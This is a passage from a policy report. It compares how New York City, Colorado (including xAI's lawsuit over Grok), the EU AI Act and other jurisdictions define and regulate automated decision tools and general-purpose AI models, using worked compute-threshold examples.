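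In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

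Weak enforcement was part of the failure, because the comptroller's staff found the 17 potential violations under the same narrow rules that the agency was using. These were only potential violations, though, and 32 companies is a small sample. The agency has promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. Better enforcement will catch covered employers who do nothing to comply, but it can't do much about an employer who stays outside the definition by keeping the score's weight just below the interview's.

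Other legislators have since tried different approaches. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who reviewed these laws, describe amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. Illinois also requires notice, but it prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well, so compliance depends on outcomes and not only on paperwork. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

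### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set a much lower threshold. The bill, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated any "high-risk artificial intelligence system", using the same "high-risk" label as the EU. Its definition of an AI system also resembles the EU's and depends on whether the system "infers" how to produce outputs, so it left the same doubt about whether regression counts.

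Colorado's law classed a system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A substantial factor was anything generated by an AI system that helped make the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". A hiring score with a 20 per cent weight can alter an outcome, so Colorado's law would have covered an employer who used one, although New York's did not.

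Colorado's law also imposed heavier duties. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. Developers had to document their systems, publish a statement on how they managed the risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they learned of discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. When they turned someone down, they had to give the reasons, a chance to correct the person's data, and an appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some of these duties.

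The act then excluded a long list of technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and AI-enabled video games. The last item was general chatbots, meaning technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations or answer questions, provided that a usage policy prohibited it from generating discriminatory or harmful content. This exclusion looks like a deliberate attempt to separate chatbots from decision tools.

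But the act excluded the listed technologies from the high-risk category only "unless" they made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision when deployed. That was already the test for whether any system was high-risk, so the list excluded nothing that the test would have covered. A chatbot was judged by the same test as other software, and having a usage policy made no difference. The act also required every chatbot, high-risk or not, to be disclosed as an AI system where that wasn't obvious.

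Legislators had a sensible reason for the condition: they wanted to keep anyone from abusing the exclusion for harmless technologies. Without it, a lender could have avoided the act by putting its scoring model in a spreadsheet, or a landlord by asking a chatbot which tenant to choose. But the condition also left the exclusion with no effect.

### The claim that the act would control Grok

The act never took effect. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot and language model are both called Grok, sued the Colorado attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court.

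In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that Grok was a high-risk AI system. Grok is a general-purpose model that people can use to screen résumés, speed up mortgage underwriting or draft a patient's discharge summary. xAI reasoned that the act would apply to Grok because some people rely on it for consequential decisions, and that the company would have to change Grok's outputs to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This, it argued, would force it to express the state's views on race and other contested subjects, in breach of the US Constitution's First Amendment guarantee of free speech. The complaint describes at length how developers build value judgements into a model through their choice of training data, feedback and standing instructions.

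xAI brought six constitutional claims in all. It also argued that the act was too vague, that it regulated business outside Colorado, and that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by permitting discrimination in favour of diversity.

Much of xAI's reading of the definition is reasonable. The act covered "any content" about a person used as a basis for a consequential decision. If a recruiter pasted a résumé into Grok and relied on the reply, Grok was a substantial factor, and the chatbot exclusion did not exempt it. The act left unclear whether this made Grok high-risk everywhere or only in the recruiter's hands. The words "when deployed" suggest the second reading, but the developer's duties attached to the developer "of a high-risk artificial intelligence system", and xAI develops only one Grok. If a developer cannot tell from the act whether its product is covered,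 the act has a real problem, but that supports the vagueness claim better than the speech claim.

The speech claim is weaker because xAI's main duty as a developer would have been to take reasonable care against discrimination arising from Grok's "intended and contracted uses". If xAI sells Grok to employers for screening applicants, a rule against discriminatory screening regulates a hiring product. If xAI does not intend that use, the duty doesn't cover the risk a recruiter creates by trying it anyway. The discrimination also had to be unlawful, and an answer about history or politics that offends someone is not unlawful treatment of that person.

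The examples in the complaint do not help xAI here. To show that models differ in ideology, xAI cites Google's Gemini drawing popes and Vikings as people of colour, chatbots' answers on whether gun bans reduce murder, and a riddle about whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away. These are evidence about chatbots in conversation, but xAI used them against a law on tools for decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan or home.

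A better version of the argument relies on the underlying model. The same parameters produce Grok's résumé rankings and its opinions on gun control. If a company had to retrain the model to make the rankings fair, the opinions might change too, and a law on hiring would then have affected speech. This could happen, but a company can also comply by giving the hiring product its own instructions, restricting what the model sees about each applicant, testing the rankings, or declining to sell the model for hiring. These options change one system built on the model and leave the public chatbot alone.

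The separate duties to publish statements and file reports would have required xAI to describe its own product and how it managed discrimination risks, regardless of Grok's output. American courts usually accept compulsory factual disclosures about products more readily than compulsory opinions, but a company can reasonably dispute whether a statement on "algorithmic discrimination" is fact or opinion. The act also contained a clause cancelling any obligation that adversely affected freedom of speech. Developers would have had to guess which obligations the clause cancelled, even though it seemed to answer xAI's objection completely.

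xAI also stretched the act's exemption for diversity. According to the complaint, the act permitted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption in the act was for using a system solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those purposes. Advertising a job more widely fits that wording much better than preferring one finalist to another does, though a court might still have objected to it.

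The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department argues mainly on equal protection grounds. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces a passage in which the department contends that companies using these tools would have to monitor outcomes by group and adjust their systems whenever disparities appeared, even if no court had found anything unlawful. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department claims that the act both compels and authorises discrimination.

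This argument doesn't depend on confusing chatbots with decision tools, since it applies equally to a lender using a logistic regression. Whether it is right depends on how far a state may go in making companies watch for unequal results, which is an old dispute in American discrimination law. Colorado can point to the word "unlawful" in the act, which meant that a disparity alone was not a breach. But a cautious company might well have adjusted its system before asking whether a disparity was unlawful.

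No court has ruled on any of this, and Colorado never filed a defence of the 2024 act. The complaint cites Weiser's own description of the bill in 2025 as "really problematic". Within three weeks of the complaint being filed, both sides agreed to wait for the legislature.

### The replacement

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes it as having broad bipartisan support. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology" as the regulated category. The new term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, such as a score, ranking or "other information", that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law imposes duties when the technology "materially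 influences" a consequential decision.

Lawyers have called the new act both broader and narrower than the old one, and both descriptions are correct. It is broader because its definition does not require a system to infer or learn. It would cover both banks in the earlier example, the one using regression and the one using decision trees, as well as a lender whose software applies a formula that a manager wrote in 1995. In this respect, the act's definition resembles the umbrella term "automated systems" that Williams and Winters proposed.

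The required link to the decision is narrower than under the 2024 act, when it was enough that an output could affect the outcome. To materially influence a decision, an output must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A score with a 20 per cent weight probably still counts if it moved someone up or down the list, which makes the test much wider than New York's. The test is also harder to apply, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the score.

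The same uses of software therefore fall differently under the three laws:

| Use in hiring | New York City | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned score outweighs every other factor | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A learned score counts for 20 per cent, an interview for 80 | Outside | Covered | Covered if it affects the outcome |
| Hiring software applies a points formula that a manager wrote | Outside | Doubtful | Covered if it affects the outcome |
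| A language model writes a summary of each applicant | Probably outside | Covered if the employer relies on it | Outside if it only summarises |
| A job seeker asks a general chatbot for career advice | Outside | Only a duty to disclose that it is AI | Outside |

The row on summaries shows a loss of protection. The 2026 act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A separate exclusion for summaries applies only if the system produces no ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision, but the first exclusion has no such limit. Summaries with the name-dependent wording that Nghiem and colleagues found may influence a recruiter who never sees a score.

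The new list of excluded technologies also has a gap that the old one didn't. It excludes calculators, databases and spam filters outright, without the "unless" that kept the old list from having any effect. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they need human analysis and contain no machine learning or language model. The exclusion for databases has no such conditions, so a company that sells landlords access to eviction records could argue that it sells a database. The exclusion for fraud prevention is also broad, and depending on how courts read it, software that flags a benefits claim as suspicious could delay someone's payments without being subject to the act.

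For chatbots, the legislature rewrote the condition for exclusion, which answers much of xAI's complaint. A chatbot is now excluded if no one has sold, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and if its usage policy prohibits such use. Previously, the policy had to restrict what the chatbot said. If a recruiter breaks the new policy by using a general chatbot to rank applicants, the law probably covers the recruiter's use, because the recruiter intended it. The chatbot's developer has no disclosure duties in that case, because those apply only where the tool was marketed, configured or contracted for such decisions. The duty therefore falls on the party who knew about the decision. In the same session, Colorado passed a separate act on conversational AI services, HB 26-1263, instead of regulating both kinds of product in one law.

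### Lighter duties

The general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination is gone, along with the requirements for impact assessments, risk-management programmes and reports to the attorney general. The diversity exemption from that duty is gone too. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Developers must tell the companies that use their tools, called deployers, what the tools are for, what kinds of data trained them and their known limits, and must warn of significant updates. A deployer must give notice before it uses a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to find out more. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have authority to overrule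 the result and not default to the tool's output. Colorado's standard for human involvement is stricter than New York's, under which a tool can fall outside the law if a person gives the interview slightly more weight than the score.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out a change in liability that may matter more than the notices. If a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the developer and deployer share responsibility according to fault, and they cannot contract out of it. A clause is void if it makes a customer cover the developer's losses from the developer's own discriminatory conduct. Without this rule, the party with more bargaining power could push the whole risk onto the other.

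The act makes large exemptions for particular industries. Most of it does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, including health insurers and most hospitals, except when they make employment decisions or decide who gets financial help with medical bills. Narayanan's example of the insurer and the predicted hospital stay therefore falls largely outside the act, even though the act names health care and insurance among the areas it covers. Colorado has a separate statute on insurers' use of algorithms, and the 2024 act had also treated insurers under that statute as compliant. The exemption makes sense if the other statute works well, but it means patients do not get the notice, explanation and human review under the act that a rejected tenant would get.

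Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that this level of staffing will find few violations among companies that disclose nothing.

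The law's effect depends largely on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The interim draft of October 2026 includes a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption should be narrowed to match the statute. The comments also asked that the duties start no earlier than twelve months after the final rules, because the attorney general had said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. A presumption would help with the problem of proof, since a company that ranks applicants by score would have to show that the ranking made no difference. Without one, companies could resolve doubtful cases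 in their own favor, as New York employers do.

### Where the suit stands

The lawsuit is still open, although the act it challenged will never take effect. On 27 April 2026, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered the attorney general not to begin any enforcement until the court had dealt with xAI's request for an injunction. The order is not limited to xAI, and it covers any replacement the legislature enacted in the same session, which includes the new act.

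xAI must file its request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. It will probably have to amend a good deal. The duty that was supposed to make xAI change Grok's answers has disappeared, and the company can keep its general chatbot outside the act through its marketing and its terms of use. If it sells Grok for hiring or lending, it can still object to the disclosures, but that is a much smaller claim than the one it filed in April.

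The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, updated on 16 November, showed no request for an injunction. If the attorney general adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI will have until 29 January 2027 to file. The order protects anything a company does until 14 days after the court rules, so unless the court changes the order, violations in the act's first weeks will probably never be punished.

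## General-purpose models in an EU law built around uses

Like Colorado's new act, the EU AI Act regulates products according to their purpose, which is easy to identify for most products, such as credit scorers. The large language model in the earlier example is harder to classify because its developer's four customers use it for four different purposes. When its training ended, it was not meant for hiring or any other particular job. EU legislators dealt with this problem while negotiating the Act by adding separate rules that sort models by capability. They kept the use-based rules for systems, and it is still unclear how those rules apply to a product with so many possible uses.

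### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

*AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal divided AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk. A developer that only rented out a language model would have had very few duties, because a model without a set use has no obvious place in any of the three classes. The heavy duties would have fallen on, for example, a recruitment firm that turned the model into a product for sorting applicants. Among other duties, a provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for possible bias. But the recruitment firm would never have seen the model's training data, and the developer, which had, would have had no clear duty to describe it.

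A second reason to regulate the model itself is that every system inherits the capabilities of the model inside it, and an inspector who looks at one application may never notice them (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The paper's example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and later safety tuning, and rules about a particular app don't change that.

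OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council and the Parliament were still working on the AI Act. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe as a late addition with its own framework. The final Act therefore classifies systems by use and models by capability. DLA Piper notes that a developer must follow both sets of rules if it puts its own general-purpose model into a high-risk system.

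The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers under it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, so that those companies can meet their own obligations. This last duty only partly solves the recruitment firm's problem, because the firm receives a description of the data rather than the data itself.

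Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public parameters and no charge for use, do not have to produce either kind of documentation. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

### What counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. It mentions self-supervision, which is training on raw material without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text, but a model trained another way could still qualify. The article exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

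A developer cannot rely on that exemption merely by keeping a model in-house. The Commission considers a model to be on the market even if its maker uses it only for internal processes, provided those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system based on general-purpose models such as GPT-5. The recruitment firm's ranking tool contains a general-purpose model but serves one purpose, so it is an ordinary AI system in a high-risk category. The Act has no comparable rules for narrow models, so it covers a credit-scoring model only through the system that uses it.

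Article 51 then sets apart general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which have high-impact capabilities. The Commission explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this can't be measured directly, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. FLOP here is a total, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the Commission's figures as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of computation used to train a model.

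The presumption can be wrong in both directions, so the Act allows for corrections. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue there that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so an unsuccessful argument doesn't delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must also adjust the threshold as technology develops, because a fixed number would become less accurate at identifying the most advanced models.

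Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their precautions since.

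A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 or by proving that another method is adequate. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give a company a legal presumption that it complies, so following the code does not provide one. According to Marcelin, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Schwab and colleagues add that the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to extend the code to companies that have not signed it.

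### Working out the compute

The phrases "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks" do not specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, provide an "indicative criterion". Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

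Developers can estimate the compute before training. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Total training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

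Suppose the model in the running example has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is 63 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model and 63 per cent of the threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 floating-point operations. Based on compute alone, the developer owes the ordinary duties for general-purpose models but not the extra ones for systemic risk. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the higher threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Further training could also take this model past it, because Article 51 refers to cumulative compute. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26, about sixteen times the compute this model used.

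Many newer large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the advertised number.

The lower threshold corresponds to much smaller models. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which the formula puts at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's working paper, written before the consultation, had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. A billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold after less than 2 trillion tokens. The Stack, a technology news site, reported when the guidelines appeared that the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. The criterion therefore covers hundreds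 of models, many of them from companies not generally considered to be at the frontier.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

### Large models that do one thing

A model can take a lot of compute to train and still have a narrow use. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, meets both parts of the criterion, since a transcript is text, but the Commission treats it as outside the definition. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and gives transcription and sharpening low-resolution images as examples.

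A weather model with the same compute would not meet the criterion, because it produces temperatures, pressures and wind speeds, not language, pictures or video. A chess program would not meet it either, because it produces moves.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the 2025 criterion | General-purpose under the Act | Presumed systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^23 | Yes, just | Probably | No |
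| Language model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes, just |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow | No |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, unless it shows generality some other way | No |

The weather model can still cause harm and be subject to regulation. If an electricity company uses it in a safety component of the grid, the resulting system can be high-risk. The use-based rules are adequate for a model with one use, so the legislators did not need a separate chapter for it.

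The second half of the criterion is less convincing than the first. The Commission chose these kinds of output because they allow flexible content generation across many tasks. That is plausible for language, since people can put almost any intellectual task into words. An image generator, though, turns descriptions into pictures, which could be counted as one task or thousands. The same difficulty came up with AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as general-purpose. It produces molecular structures, so it does not meet the Commission's criterion, although a biochemist may find it more versatile than an image generator.

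The Commission says that the criterion is not absolute, and that a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is general enough. But a company with a model near the border has only examples from either side and no test for generality. Transcription is likely to cause disputes. If a vendor replaces its transcriber with a general language model that also accepts sound, customers may see the same product with fewer spelling mistakes, but the model inside is now subject to the duties in the chapter on models.

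### When a general-purpose system counts as high-risk

A finished product such as ChatGPT is a high-risk system if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The definitions and compute thresholds don't decide how to classify it. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A product advertised as able to help with anything could therefore have no high-risk purpose, because the provider never named one, or it could have all of them.

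The European Commission chose something close to the second reading in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Paragraph 12 covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The provider has to state the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, so forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

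Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on the model in the running example. Its terms of service forbid using the assistant to evaluate job applicants, but its website has a page for human resources departments with a video of a manager uploading forty résumés and asking for the best five. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk. If the company deletes the page and the video and puts the same restriction in its user guide, contracts and technical documentation, the assistant probably isn't high-risk, although the software is unchanged. The draft paragraph covers only documents and presentation, so on its wording the company does not have to make the assistant refuse résumés. The law firm William Fry advises providers of general-purpose systems and office "copilots" to back contractual exclusions with operational measures, which is more cautious than the text strictly requires.

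Paragraph 12 of the draft fits awkwardly with the Act because it uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended. The Act distinguishes an intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the Commission notes two paragraphs earlier that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. A provider could fairly object that it never specified hiring as a use, and that Article 3(12) refers to what a provider specifies, not to what it fails to rule out. The reply is that a company that advertises its product for everything has specified hiring. Without a rule like this, a vendor could sell to recruiters and avoid every duty by keeping its advertising vague. The reply seems right for the company with the video, but it is weaker for a company that describes its chatbot as a general assistant and says nothing about employers.

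Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports business groups' concern that the draft would bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, into the high-risk class. Full compliance would be very hard for the provider of a general assistant. It would have to manage risks, test accuracy and arrange human oversight for every use in Annex III at once, including hiring, exam grading, credit and asylum. These duties would cover all its users, though the great majority want help with tasks such as writing an email. So nearly every provider will exclude the Annex III uses, and the rule will mostly affect what companies write and advertise. The rule is still useful because it forces a vendor either to give up selling to recruiters or to accept the duties that come with recruitment software.

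The duties still apply if a recruiter ignores the exclusion. Under Article 25(1), whoever changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. Like Colorado's new act, this puts the burden on the party that knew about the decision, but the EU burden is far heavier than Colorado's notices and explanations. A small firm with an ordinary chatbot subscription could become responsible for technical documentation and risk management for a product whose workings it cannot inspect. The documentation that model developers must supply may not help, because it goes to companies that build the model into a system, and this firm only uses a system that another company built. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

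The draft on high-risk systems was open for consultation from 19 May to 23 July 2026, including an extension. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. DLA Piper's guide still listed the document as a draft in November, and the Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts. Providers have time to see it before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses start in December 2027.

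### Where the model ends

The Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so people must be able to tell a model from a system. It defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. Sun and colleagues say this is common. In the documents and papers they reviewed, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems or related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which describe a model merely as part of a system.

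Most of the official definitions go back to two sources, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a 2019 OECD paper. Sun and colleagues found two ideas of what a model is. One treats it as a product of training, made of parameters and an architecture, and their own definition follows this idea. The other treats it as a representation of something in the world. This suits weather models but fits large language models poorly, because they are not obviously models *of* anything, especially after further training as helpful assistants.

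In the AlienChat case, the Chinese court convicted the companion app's developers because of components they had added, so the fault was in the system, as Sun and colleagues define the term. This seems fair, because the same model could have been answering tax questions in another company's app.

The outcome would be harder to justify if the app's developers had used a different method. An app maker that wants its companion to flirt can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which changes only the system. Or it can train the model further on a billion tokens of flirtatious dialogue, which changes the parameters and therefore the model. Users might not notice the difference. In the second case, a rule that makes the model's provider responsible for faults in the model would penalize the original developer for something the app maker did.

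The Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider of one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. The app maker's billion tokens take 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/15,000 of the original model's training compute. Even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data.

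This rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork they could not complete. But it depends on how much computing a change took, not on how much the model's behaviour changed, and a short round of further training can give a model a new persona. The app maker in the example altered the model but has no duties as a model provider, only duties for the system. If it had published the altered model for others to use, instead of an app, the chapter on models would hardly apply to it.

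Italy's data protection authority made the opposite mistake in its dispute with OpenAI. Its 2023 complaint was about how the model, GPT-3.5, was made, but its order applied to ChatGPT. The remedy was a set of disclosures, which also applied to ChatGPT and could not affect any personal data already embedded in the model. An order against one chatbot also does not cover other companies' products that run on the same model.

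The authority may have had no better option, because removing one person's data from the parameters of a finished model is difficult and retraining the model from the beginning is expensive. The AI Act's chapter on models at least places duties on the right company at the right stage, since the training summary and copyright policy it requires concern the model itself, whatever product the model ends up in. But the chapter does not require a developer to delete anything, so an authority with the same complaint today would still have to rely on data protection law.

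Companies can also use the boundary to defend themselves. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from as many as three billion images. When regulators objected that this violated people's privacy, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of encoded faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, so this case is weaker evidence than the other two that the boundary decides outcomes.

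### How other jurisdictions define the class

EU law is unusual in separating models from systems. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China because they were interested in places that have to govern models built elsewhere. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that were in some way directed at general-purpose AI, of which 42 defined it or something close to it, with 52 definitions between them.

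Just over two thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the feature that makes a model general. Most of these describe breadth by listing kinds of content, such as text, images and sound. Eighteen define only "generative AI", by what it produces, and mention none of the six features the researchers looked for, which included task variety, scale, training on unlabelled data and use as a foundation for other systems. The single definitions from Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan are all among these eighteen. Such a definition could cover a narrow program that only generates birdsong but exclude a model that sorts, predicts and plans across many fields and outputs only numbers.

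The definitions are also vague about whether they cover models or systems, a distinction that only the EU draws in binding law. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the sense of Article 3(66). Another eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model, and eight more refer only to "AI" or "technology". A company reading one of these may not be able to tell whether a rule applies to training a model, selling a product built on it, or both.

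Only five binding instruments define the class: the EU AI Act, a Korean act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI by courts. The Australian standard binds suppliers of internet services and the Brazilian resolution binds the courts themselves, so neither regulates a company for developing a model. Fifteen other binding instruments impose obligations without defining the class, while nearly half of the non-binding instruments define it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise in non-binding instruments, where precision matters least.

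That conclusion is a little harsh. A guide for civil servants who use chatbots has to explain what generative AI is, and defining it by its output is enough for that. Some binding rules don't need a definition of general-purpose AI. One of the Brazilian rules in the sample concerns people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and it makes no difference to voters whether a general-purpose model or a single-purpose program made the material. The missing definitions matter mainly where a government wants to impose duties on developers. Few governments outside the EU have tried to do so, and none legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

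Countries without a leading AI developer may be right not to try to constrain one. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, thinks these countries can do little to constrain a developer and should concentrate on how companies and public bodies use AI. Use-based categories are enough for that purpose. But a country that regulates only uses has to accept whatever capabilities the developer built in.

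Schwab and colleagues describe their paper as a working draft with several limits. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, not at random, and warn against generalising from them. The data stop at 30 July 2026 and cover what the texts require, not whether anyone obeys or enforces them. The team had no sufficiently fluent reader for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, so it used AI-assisted translation with checks. The six features come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU's definitions have all six.

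The finding about generality may also be partly a product of the method, because the researchers included documents that define nothing broader than generative AI. When they reran the main analysis without the twelve documents that qualified only on that ground, duties still fell on those who use AI or distribute its outputs, and seldom on model developers. But the remaining documents focused somewhat more on models than the full sample did, because the excluded ones were disproportionately non-binding guidance on using generative tools.

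## California's compute threshold for frontier models

Schwab and colleagues used California's Senate Bill 53 to decide which countries to include in their survey, which did not cover the United States. They counted a country as home to a frontier developer if a company based there had trained a model using at least 10^26 operations of compute, the threshold in the bill. By outside estimates, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had not trained such a model. The threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California's legislature first adopted the 10^26 threshold in 2024, in a bill that the governor vetoed partly because it classified models by size and cost. A year later, he signed Senate Bill 53, which used the same threshold.

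### The vetoed bill

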